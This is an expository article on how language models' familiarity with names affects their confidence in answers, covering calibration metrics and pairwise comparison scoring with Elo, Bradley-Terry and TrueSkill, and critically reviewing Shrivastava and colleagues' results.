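# How language models' prior knowledge shapes their confidence in their own answers

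## Confidence, knowledge and familiarity, and how they are measured

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers factual questions using what its parameters retain from that training, and it can also estimate the probability that its answer is right. This estimate is the model's confidence. People use it to decide which answers to check, so it matters whether the estimate depends on the model having learned the fact or only on its familiarity with the names in the question.

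A language model could easily know that Joseph Aspdin, a Leeds bricklayer, patented Portland cement in 1824, but not know that Charles Darwin's paternal grandmother was born Mary Howard. Darwin appears in far more text than Aspdin does, but little of it mentions this grandmother, whereas the few texts that mention Aspdin usually mention Portland cement too.

Familiarity is how strongly training has established a name, topic or phrase in the model, whether or not the model has the fact asked for. It is high for Darwin and low for Aspdin. Item-level knowledge is whether the model can correctly answer a particular question. In the example, it can answer the one about Aspdin but not the one about Darwin. Both differ from output consistency, which is how strongly the model's answer probabilities concentrate on one option. Consistency can be high even when the answer is wrong. Darwin's mother and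 wife were both born Wedgwood, so a model that lacks his grandmother's name might wrongly answer "Wedgwood" nineteen times out of twenty.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, asked models which of two questions they were more confident of having answered correctly. The title could mean that models are more confident when they know the relevant fact, in which case low confidence would help users find mistakes. It could also mean that models are more confident when the names in a question are familiar. A model might then be more confident in a wrong answer about Darwin's grandmother because Darwin's name is familiar, which would mislead the user.

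The test that separates these readings is whether familiarity changes confidence when correctness stays fixed. Let p be the chance that a model answers a question correctly. If two questions have the same p and the more familiar name makes the model more confident in its answer to one of them, the difference is familiarity bias. If confidence depends only on p, there is no such bias, though the model may still be more confident about famous names because p is higher for them.

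To hold p fixed, researchers can ask for the same fact several times, in several forms. This estimates p better than sorting answers into right and wrong, because a right answer may be a lucky guess. If more of the right answers about obscure people are guesses, then even a confidence that matched p perfectly would be lower for those answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) collected eight responses to every question and graded the question by the share that were correct. It counted a fact as known only if more than half the responses were correct on each of the four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in the order of the source text and two in reverse.

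### Why famous names deserve some extra confidence

Models are right more often about famous things. Mallen and colleagues (2022) showed this for an earlier generation of models in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built some 14,000 questions from 16 types of relation in the Wikidata knowledge base, such as who directed a film or which country a place is in, and measured the fame of the entity in each question by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The correlation between log page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-003 and about 0.1 for the much smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B. GPT-3 davinci-003 correctly answered 35% of all the questions, but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects.

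Current models know far more than earlier ones, but they still recall facts about popular topics more reliably than facts about obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues distinguished storing a fact, which they tested by giving the model the original text up to the missing word, from recalling it when asked. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored above 98% on direct questions about famous entities. Frontier models' recall of niche entities in its entertainment category was high but lower, at 78% in the example it gives.

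A well-calibrated model's confidence should correlate with fame if the model is more accurate about famous people. If it answers 85% of questions about famous people correctly and 60% of questions about obscure ones, its average confidence should differ by 25 points between the two groups. A bias would be a larger gap, or a gap that remains when comparing questions about famous and obscure people that the model is equally likely to get right.

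Accuracy does not always rise with an entity's fame, which is another reason to measure it rather than infer it from fame. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on "country" questions was high at every level of fame, probably because a name often suggests where its bearer comes from. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that the share of relevant facts GPT-5.4 produced rose from 0.34 for the least popular entities to 0.47 for the most popular, while the share of its statements that were correct fell from 0.69 to 0.62. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose with popularity.

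Fame is also an imperfect proxy for a model's familiarity with something, because the model's training may not closely reflect how much attention that thing gets in the world. Measures of fame can also differ from each other. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, found a correlation of 0.62 between English and Chinese Wikipedia page views for rivers, but 0.16 for natural disasters. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, estimated familiarity with 1,440 Polish entities from models' internal activations. The estimates correlated moderately with page views in models adapted to Polish (average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57), but the correlation was at most 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families. If a study uses page views and finds no effect on confidence, the reason may be that page views poorly measured what its model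 was familiar with.

### The same problem in people

Psychologists have studied this confound for decades under the name "feeling of knowing", the sense that an answer is in memory, before one has found it or after one has failed to. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on unfamiliar two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some of them many times. Participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it, too little time to find the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve and 20 seconds if they chose to calculate, and the payoffs strongly favoured correct retrievals. Most choices were sound. But when a practised addition came back as a multiplication, the familiar numbers made people just as likely to think they knew the answer, even though they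 did not. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) argues instead that the feeling comes from the search itself. It grows stronger the more that comes to mind and the more easily it comes, whether or not any of it is correct. In the Darwin question, Reder and Ritter's account would trace misplaced confidence to the familiar name "Darwin", while Koriat's would trace it to how easily "Wedgwood" comes to mind.

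These researchers had to vary familiarity while holding knowledge constant, either by intervening or by matching. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, intervened by having people first rate some cue words for pleasantness, which made those words more familiar. This raised people's feeling of knowing the words paired with those cues but left recall unchanged. The result was less clear with general-knowledge questions, where exposure to the answer also raised the feeling of knowing. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, showed participants certain arithmetic problems repeatedly but let them answer only two times in seven. The problems became familiar while the answers mostly did not, and participants' choice to retrieve an answer rather than calculate it depended on how familiar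 the problem was.

In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) matched questions about familiar and unfamiliar referents, such as the ballets *Swan Lake* and *The Legend of Joseph*, for rough difficulty. People put their chance of recognising the right answer at 49% on average for the familiar referents and 33% for the unfamiliar ones. The number of candidate answers a question could bring to mind also affected these estimates, but mainly when the referent was familiar, so the cue-familiarity and accessibility accounts seem to describe stages of one process. These findings about people supply designs for testing language models, but they don't show that models work the same way. One weakness of matching is that two questions of equal difficulty can differ in other respects besides familiarity.

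### Ways of getting a confidence

With a person, one asks. With a model there are more options, and they need not agree.

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every candidate token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (a 2025 paper) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence of about 0.71. This measure depends on the wording, so a model that knows a fact but has two good ways to phrase it will split its probability between them.

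Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording by asking the model the same question n times and using the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. If 19 of 20 answers are "Wedgwood", the confidence is 0.95.

The other method is to have the model state its confidence as a number. Shrivastava and colleagues used a prompt that asks for an answer and a score between 0 and 1 in the same reply. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model answers first, then is given the question with its own full response and gives a score from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) has the model judge whether the proposed answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) varies the apparent author of the answer, comparing prompts that present it as the model's own with prompts that present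 it as the user's.

The effect of familiarity on confidence probably depends on whether the model rates its confidence before or after answering. Before answering, the model can base its rating only on the question, where a famous name is the most noticeable part. After answering, the rating can also reflect how strongly the model favors its answer. Fame may therefore have a large effect on confidence in one set-up and a small effect in another without the two results contradicting each other.

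All of these methods rate one answer at a time, so they measure absolute confidence. Researchers measure relative confidence by asking the model which of two questions it is more confident it answered correctly. No method has performed best in every comparison. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that favoured stated numbers, token probabilities or agreement among samples, and shows that the ranking of stated and token confidence can change with how it is measured, even for the same answers.

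### Calibration, and finding the errors

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Seven in ten of the answers a model rates at 0.7 should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half 0.6 and gets 60% of them right, the ECE is 0.10.

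A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and assigns 0.5 confidence to every answer. All its answers fall in one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is needed to pick out errors. AUROC measures it directly, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model whose confidence is always 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, and perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1.

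Selective classification AUC, the main measure in Shrivastava and colleagues' paper, asks what a user gains by discarding the doubtful answers. Let A(c) be the accuracy on the fraction c of questions where the model is most confident. The AUC is the average of A(c) as c runs from 0 to 1. Call the model's overall accuracy a. If confidence carries no information, the most confident answers are no better than the rest, so A(c) = a throughout and the AUC is a. If confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, A(c) is 1 until the correct answers run out at c = a, and after that it is a/c. Integrating the two pieces gives

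AUC = a + a ln(1/a).

When accuracy a is 0.8, uninformative confidence scores 0.80 and perfect confidence scores about 0.98, so a gain of 2 points covers about a ninth of the 18-point range. When a is 0.5, the range runs from 0.50 to 0.85. Because uninformative confidence scores the same as the model's accuracy, a strong model with uninformative confidence can outscore a weak model with excellent confidence. The measure is therefore safest for comparing methods on the same model and the same answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess their own performance, describes measures from psychology that divide discrimination by skill at the task for this reason.

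None of these scores shows whether confidence follows knowledge or familiarity. For example, a model might be asked equal numbers of questions about famous and obscure people. It knows the answers to 90% of the questions about famous people and 50% of those about obscure people, and answers wrongly whenever it doesn't know. If its confidence depends only on fame, at 0.9 for every famous person and 0.5 for every obscure one, its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.74, and its selective classification AUC is 0.84, more than halfway from the uninformative 0.70 to the perfect 0.95. Within each group, however, its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. The model would be more confident in its wrong answer about Darwin's grandmother than in its correct answer about Aspdin's cement.

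## How comparisons between questions become confidence scores

A user who wants to find a model's likely errors has to rank its answers by confidence. The model's stated confidence scores often give only a rough ranking because many are identical. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 to half of its answers across 12 question sets. A user who wanted to keep only the most confident quarter would have no basis for choosing among these tied answers. The paper also gives some evidence that the ties themselves make errors harder to find. Mixing in Llama 2's answer probabilities raised GPT-4's average selective classification AUC from 80.5% to 83.4%. A weight of only 0.001 on Llama 2 also worked well, even though a weight that small does little except break ties among GPT-4's scores.

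Newer models also bunch their stated confidence at a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42.1% and was right on 85% of those. Bunching limits what a user can do with stated confidence, but the numbers were still informative, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88.

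In their 2025 paper, Shrivastava and colleagues proposed asking a model which of two questions it is more confident about answering correctly, instead of asking for a numerical confidence score. They argue that models see few realistic examples of graded confidence in training, and so may have little basis for telling 85% from 90%. Choosing between two questions is simpler, and the second question gives the model a reference point. Similarly, people who rate model outputs for training often pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. Tests of the method are described later.

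### The procedure

The model first answers every question in the set. For each question, a program then draws n other questions at random and shows the model each pair, together with its own answers to both. The prompt asks, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?", and the model must name one of the two. Each reply is a confidence preference. A rank aggregation algorithm turns the whole list of preferences into one raw score per question, and a final step rescales the raw scores to run from 0 to 1:

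rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Random pairing keeps the number of comparisons down. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of questions, which is why *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) also recommends comparing only some of them. Shrivastava and colleagues used 250 questions from each dataset, which make 31,125 pairs. They tried 5, 10 and 15 comparisons per question. With 15, there are 3,750 comparisons, which cover at most 12% of the pairs. Each question then takes part in about 30 comparisons on average, because it can also be picked as an opponent for other questions.

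Thirty comparisons give a fairly rough estimate. If the model would prefer a certain question to 70% of random opponents, the share of 30 comparisons that the question wins has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The method gives nearly every question its own score, but small differences between scores mean little. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found a similar problem with another way of getting finer scores. Asking for a single stated confidence gave users between 1 and 13 distinct levels at which to set a cut-off. Combining the replies to ten queries gave as many as 282 levels, but sometimes sorted the cases less well than the single number did.

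The prompt also doesn't allow ties. If the model is certain of both answers, it must still pick one, and its choice will depend on something other than a difference in certainty.

### Elo

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. Here each question is a player, and it wins a match when the model picks it as the one it is more confident about. Every question starts with a rating of 1000. If two questions have ratings x and y, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

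P = 1 / (1 + 10^((y − x)/K)).

Questions with equal ratings each have a 0.5 chance of winning, and a lead of K points gives the higher-rated question a chance of 10/11, or about 0.91. After the match, the winner gains K(1 − P) points, where P is its predicted chance of winning, and the loser loses the same number. The ratings therefore change more after an upset than after an expected result. The paper's displayed equation swaps x and y, which would make the higher-rated question more likely to lose, but its pseudocode has the form given here.

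Suppose question A asks what Joseph Aspdin patented, B asks for the maiden name of Darwin's paternal grandmother, and C asks which river runs through Leeds. The model is more confident about A than about B, about A than about C, and about C than about B. One pass through these comparisons with K = 32 goes as follows.

| Match | Winner's predicted chance | Points moved | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
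| Start | – | – | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 |
| A beats B | 0.50 | 16.0 | 1016.0 | 984.0 | 1000.0 |
| A beats C | 0.76 | 7.7 | 1023.7 | 984.0 | 992.3 |
| C beats B | 0.65 | 11.4 | 1023.7 | 972.6 | 1003.7 |

The ratings span 51.0 points and C is 31.0 points above the lowest, so the rescaled scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.61 for C.

In this version, K sets both the scale for measuring rating differences and the size of each step. Chess uses a fixed scale of 400 points and a much smaller K, such as 24, so a single win between equal players raises the winner's predicted chance in a rematch from 50% to about 53%. In the paper's version, that chance rises to 91%, whatever the value of K. K doesn't affect the rescaled scores either, so the paper's default of 400 gives the same 1, 0 and 0.61.

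*Elo Uncovered* (2023), which examines the use of Elo to rank language models, warns that ratings can depend on both K and the order of the matches. In this version K cancels out, but the order matters a lot because each step is so large. Processing the same three outcomes in reverse gives C a score of 0.21 instead of 0.61. Going through the list several times is meant to let the ratings settle, but the default is one pass. For datasets with at least a hundred spare questions, Shrivastava and colleagues used a hundred of them to choose the number of passes, from 1 to 20, that gave the best AUC. This requires knowing the correct answers to those questions.

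### Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model gives each question a positive strength. If two questions have strengths s and t, the chance that the first wins is

P = s / (s + t).

Shrivastava and colleagues describe this as a different estimate of the winning chance from Elo's, but it is the same formula on another scale. Setting s = 10^(x/K) and t = 10^(y/K) turns one into the other. The difference lies in how the two methods find the scores. Elo adjusts them after each match, while Bradley-Terry looks for the set of strengths that best fits all the outcomes together. Writing each strength as e^θ, the algorithm minimises

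−Σ log P(winner beats loser) + (λ/2) Σ θ²,

where the first sum runs over all matches and the second over all questions.

The first term is smallest when the strengths make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. By itself, it would have no solution in the example, because A won every match and raising A's θ always makes the outcomes slightly more probable. The second term, called regularisation, keeps θ finite by penalising extreme values. It also makes the scores less sensitive to a few odd preferences. With the paper's default λ of 0.01, the best θ values are 3.39 for A, 0 for C and −3.39 for B.

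These values don't depend on the order of the matches, which is why *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks language models by people's votes on their answers to scientific questions, uses Bradley-Terry instead of ordinary Elo. The paper's algorithm outputs e^θ, not θ, so the strengths of A, C and B are about 29.5, 1 and 0.03. Rescaling therefore gives C a score of only 0.03, although C won one match, lost one, and lies exactly midway between A and B in θ.

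### TrueSkill

Elo and Bradley-Terry give each question a single number, with no sign of how much evidence lies behind it. TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, developed at Microsoft for matching players in online games, also tracks the uncertainty. It describes each question's skill by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A question's performance in any one match varies around its skill with standard deviation β. The chance that question 1 beats question 2 is

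P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/c), where c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

After a match, the system updates both distributions. Let t be the winner's mean minus the loser's, divided by c, and let v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the standard normal density. If draws are impossible, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls by σ²v/c, each using its own σ. The system then multiplies each variance σ² by 1 − (σ²/c²)·v(v + t). Because v is larger when the result is more surprising, upsets move the means more, as in Elo. But the steps also become smaller as σ falls, so the mean of a question that has been in many matches moves less than that of a new question.

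Every question starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, with β at 4.17. In the documentation of TrueSkill, the Python package that Shrivastava and colleagues used, one win between two new players moves their means to 29.4 and 20.6 and reduces both standard deviations to 7.17. That example uses the package's default 10% chance of a draw; with no draws, the winner's mean would be 29.2. By default, the system also adds a tiny amount of variance before each match because human players' skill changes over time. This has no obvious purpose here, since the model's answers stay the same throughout the comparisons.

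All three algorithms rank A above C and C above B, but their rescaled scores for C differ widely. The TrueSkill figures here are calculated assuming no draws.

| Algorithm | C's score, original order | C's score, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, one pass | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| TrueSkill, one pass | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These differences matter a lot to anyone who reads 0.61 as a level of confidence, but they don't affect AUROC or selective classification AUC, which depend only on how confidence ranks the answers.

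### Circular preferences

A model may be more confident about question A than B, about B than C, and about C than A. Shrivastava and colleagues report that this occasionally happens in their data. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) shows many inconsistencies in a related task, where a model picked the more likely answer from each pair of candidate answers to a trivia question about a snooker player.

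When three preferences form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them. Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large sets in general. The aggregation algorithms use other methods to find a compromise.

If a set contains only three questions and their comparisons form a circle, each question has one win and one loss. Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength, so the rescaling formula divides zero by zero and has no answer. In a larger set, comparisons with other questions would separate them.

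When three questions beat each other in a cycle, Elo separates them only because of the order of the comparisons. If A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, one pass with K = 32 leaves A at 985.7, B at 1008.3 and C at 1006.0. After rescaling, A has 0, B has 1 and C has 0.90. If the sequence had instead started with B beating C, followed by C beating A and A beating B, B would have finished last. TrueSkill also puts A last in the original sequence, with a mean of 22.9 against about 25 for the others. But A's standard deviation is still about 6, so the gap means little. Rescaling the means discards this uncertainty and stretches the gap to the full range from 0 to 1.

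More comparisons don't always solve the problem. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo ratings have a unique fixed point even when preferences are circular, but that point depends on how often each pair is compared. Pairing questions at random at least avoids favouring particular pairs.

Elo can also get the order wrong when there are no circles. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) shows that, with random pairing and enough matches, Elo recovers the true order if preferences are strongly transitive. Strongly transitive means that if the model usually prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Suppose instead that it prefers A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. A is more likely than not to win each of its matches, but B ends up with the higher rating because it wins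 72% of its matches on average, while A wins 51%.

Enough comparisons tend to cancel out random mistakes, but not a consistent bias. If the model tends to pick the question with the more famous name, the scores will be biased towards that question too.

### What a score depends on

Rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring question a 0 and the highest-scoring question a 1, even if the model answered every question correctly or every question wrongly. The scores can therefore help readers decide which answers to check first, but not how many need checking.

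A question's score also depends on the other questions in the pool. B scored 0 against A and C, but it could score 1 in a pool of questions that the model finds harder. This method can't score a question on its own, whereas a model can state a confidence of 0.7 in a single answer. To use the method in a chatbot, a developer would have to keep a pool of answered questions and compare each new one with some of them. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that Elo and TrueSkill may suit such settings, because both can update ratings as new comparisons arrive.

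The scores are also not probabilities, so C's 0.61 does not mean that the model has a 61% chance of being right about the river. Converting scores into probabilities would require measuring how often answers with similar scores are correct on a set of questions with known answers. Without that step, calibration error has no clear meaning for these scores.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests whether models that are worse at programming questions overestimate themselves more. Its relative measure of overconfidence rescales Elo and TrueSkill scores to run from 0 to 1, averages them, and subtracts the model's accuracy. But Elo only moves points from one question to another, so the average rating never changes. If ratings start at 1000, the average after rescaling is (1000 − lowest)/(highest − lowest), which is 0.5 whenever the highest and lowest ratings are equally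 far from 1000. A model with 30% accuracy would then seem overconfident by 20 points, and one with 90% accuracy would seem underconfident by 40, whatever their actual confidence. The paper reports that weaker models overestimate themselves and that stronger ones may be underconfident by this measure, but the arithmetic alone could produce that pattern. Its separate results with stated confidence don't have this problem.

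## How well comparison-based confidence predicts correct answers

Comparison scores are useful only if correct answers tend to rank above wrong ones. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on five models widely used in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets. Eight are subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and range from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and OpenbookQA (school science) also test knowledge. The other three are classed as commonsense reasoning: CommonsenseQA, SIQA (social situations) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

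Models compared questions only within the same dataset, so an algebra question was compared with other algebra questions and never with questions about law. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the method would work for a user who asks about many subjects at once.

### The two baselines

Direct prompting asks the model for an answer and a confidence score together. The prompt includes two dummy questions, with confidences of 0.4 and 0.7, to show the format. The comparison method reuses the answers from direct prompting, so both methods have the same accuracy, and any difference in their selective classification AUC comes from how well each ranks the answers.

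The other baseline, self-consistency, asks the same question 15 times with some randomness in the replies, and then combines the answers and their stated confidences. It comes from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, who tried several ways of combining them. Shrivastava and colleagues call their version "hybrid", which points to the formula that weights each reply by its confidence:

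confidence in an answer = (sum of confidences in replies giving that answer) / (sum of confidences in all replies).

The answer with the highest score becomes the final answer. Suppose a model answers the question about Darwin's grandmother five times. It answers "Wedgwood" three times, with a confidence of 0.6 each time, and "Howard" twice, with a confidence of 0.95. "Wedgwood" scores 1.8/3.7, or 0.49, and "Howard" scores 1.9/3.7, or 0.51, so the final answer is "Howard". Self-consistency can therefore change which questions the model answers correctly, as well as its confidence.

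### Gains by model

The table gives the average AUC over the 14 datasets, in percent. The comparison column uses whichever of Elo, TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry did best for that model.

| Model | Direct | Self-consistency | Comparisons | Gain over direct | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
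| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Comparisons beat direct prompting for every model, by 3.5 points on average, but they need 15 calls per question on top of the one that produces the answer. Self-consistency takes a similar amount of compute, so it is the fairer baseline. Comparisons beat it by only 1.7 points on average, or 0.9 points if Llama is excluded.

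Picking the best of three algorithms after seeing the results slightly favours the comparison method. Using TrueSkill for every model would still have given an average gain of 1.6 points over self-consistency. Using Elo would have given 1.2, and the comparison method would have done worse than self-consistency on Gemini as well as Claude. The choice of algorithm may matter less when there are more comparisons. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* cites a 2024 study by Liusie, Raina and colleagues, in which counting wins did almost as well as Bradley-Terry when every pair had been compared, and Bradley-Terry was slightly better when some pairs were missing.

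On some datasets, Shrivastava and colleagues also gave the ranking algorithms an advantage by tuning them on questions with known answers. They describe no such tuning for the baselines, although their direct prompt was the best of 24 prompts from their 2023 paper.

Direct prompting produces many tied scores, and how a study handles ties can decide which method ranks best. Tied scores allow only a few cut-offs, so a study has to fill in the curve of accuracy against coverage (the share of questions answered) between them. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared two ways of doing this. On Qwen3-32B, agreement among samples ranked first of five methods when they drew straight lines between the points, and last when they used steps. Straight lines inflate the score. If a model is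 right 80% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence, its confidence carries no information, but a line from 80% up to the conventional 100% at zero coverage averages 90%. Shrivastava and colleagues break ties at random, which gives the correct 80%, so their gains over direct prompting don't come from this scoring error.

The gains may still come partly from having fewer ties rather than from better judgment. Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer scores without any extra model calls by averaging over the possible digits of the model's stated confidence, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUC by 2.3 points over the plain stated number, but it requires token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't compare their method with anything like this.

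### Where comparisons lose

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On conceptual physics and college chemistry, comparisons with TrueSkill scored higher than self-consistency for all five models. On the three commonsense datasets, they scored lower in 12 of 15 cases, and choosing a different ranking algorithm doesn't change that count. Some of these gaps were large. On CommonsenseQA, Llama scored 92.0 with self-consistency and at best 87.0 with comparisons. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 scored 92.6 with self-consistency, 89.2 with direct prompting, in which it states a single number, and at best 87.2 with comparisons.

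One possible reason is that asking 15 times improved the answers themselves on these datasets. The tables contain no accuracy figures, so this can't be checked.

Llama's large average gain also needs a closer look. About five-sixths of its lead over self-consistency comes from just three datasets:

| Llama 3.1 405B, AUC | Direct | Self-consistency | Comparisons (TrueSkill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 35.6 | 29.3 | 45.4 |
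| Physics | 86.2 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
| Chemistry | 58.5 | 48.6 | 75.1 |

On all three datasets, self-consistency with 15 calls did worse than a single direct call. It scored 29.3 on GPQA, not far above the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four options. Something evidently went wrong with this baseline, so beating it here is little evidence that comparisons work better. The gains over direct prompting on these datasets are more convincing, because both methods rank the same answers. On the other 11 datasets, comparisons beat self-consistency by about 1 point on average, much as they do for the other models.

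Results for single datasets are also noisy. Several MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, and Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used the whole test set when it had fewer than 250. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The tables have no confidence intervals, so the 0.1-point loss for Claude is best read as a tie.

### The same results measured by AUROC

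An appendix to the 2025 paper reports each model's AUROC, which measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. TrueSkill was best or tied for best among the ranking algorithms throughout.

| Model | Direct | Self-consistency | Comparisons (TrueSkill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
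| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

In these figures, direct prompting comes last for every model, as it does in the main results. Unlike in the main results, self-consistency is ahead of comparisons for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude. Comparisons lead by 0.012 on average, but only because of Llama. Across the other four models, self-consistency is ahead by about 0.005.

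For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, comparisons have the higher AUC, but self-consistency has the higher AUROC. One possible explanation is that self-consistency separated its right and wrong answers slightly better but had fewer right answers, which lowers AUC. Part of the 1.0- and 1.8-point AUC gains from comparisons would then be due to accuracy rather than confidence.

The other possibility is that the two measures penalise different errors. For a large set of questions, AUC is approximately

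(1/N) Σ ln(1/t),

where N is the number of questions, the sum runs over the correct answers, and t is the share of all answers that rank at least as high. A correct answer at the top 1% mark adds 4.6 to the sum, while one in the middle adds 0.7. A confident mistake therefore costs far more than a mistake in the middle of the ranking, whereas AUROC treats every step in the ranking alike. If the model gives the same wrong answer all 15 times, self-consistency can put that error at the very top. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar split with another pair of measures. Agreement among GPT-4.1-mini's samples had the higher rank correlation with correctness on GPQA, but its stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to keep. That test had only 50 questions, and the differences were within the margin of error.

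AUC matters more to a user who wants a short list of very reliable answers, provided that the accuracies are similar. The evidence doesn't show that comparisons are better than repeated sampling at the narrower task of separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones, except for Llama.

### More comparisons, and reasoning aloud

Shrivastava and colleagues also varied the number of calls for two models, giving comparisons and self-consistency the same number each time. With 5 calls, comparisons already led self-consistency by 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama. For GPT-4o, the lead grew to 1.8 points with either 10 or 15 calls. For Llama, it grew to 3.2 with 10 calls and 4.9 with 15. Self-consistency's scores also change with the number of calls, so these leads don't show how much the comparison scores improved.

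Asking GPT-4o to say which question it was more confident about and explain why didn't help. Its AUC with Elo fell slightly, from 87.2 to 86.8, and the longer replies cost more. The paper attributes the failures to made-up evidence, which left the model confident in both answers.

### Judging difficulty without the answers

In one variation, GPT-4o saw the two questions but not its own answers to them. The AUC with Elo fell from 87.2 to 81.9, only 2.1 points below the 84.0 for direct prompting, where the model produces an answer. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that seeing the answers helps a lot, but that models are reasonably good at judging difficulty without them.

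The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the prompt changed in another way too. The model now had to answer "Which question is more difficult?", which doesn't specify for whom, instead of choosing the answer it was more confident about. A question can be hard for most people or models but easy for the model being tested. A cleaner test would have kept the original wording and removed only the answers.

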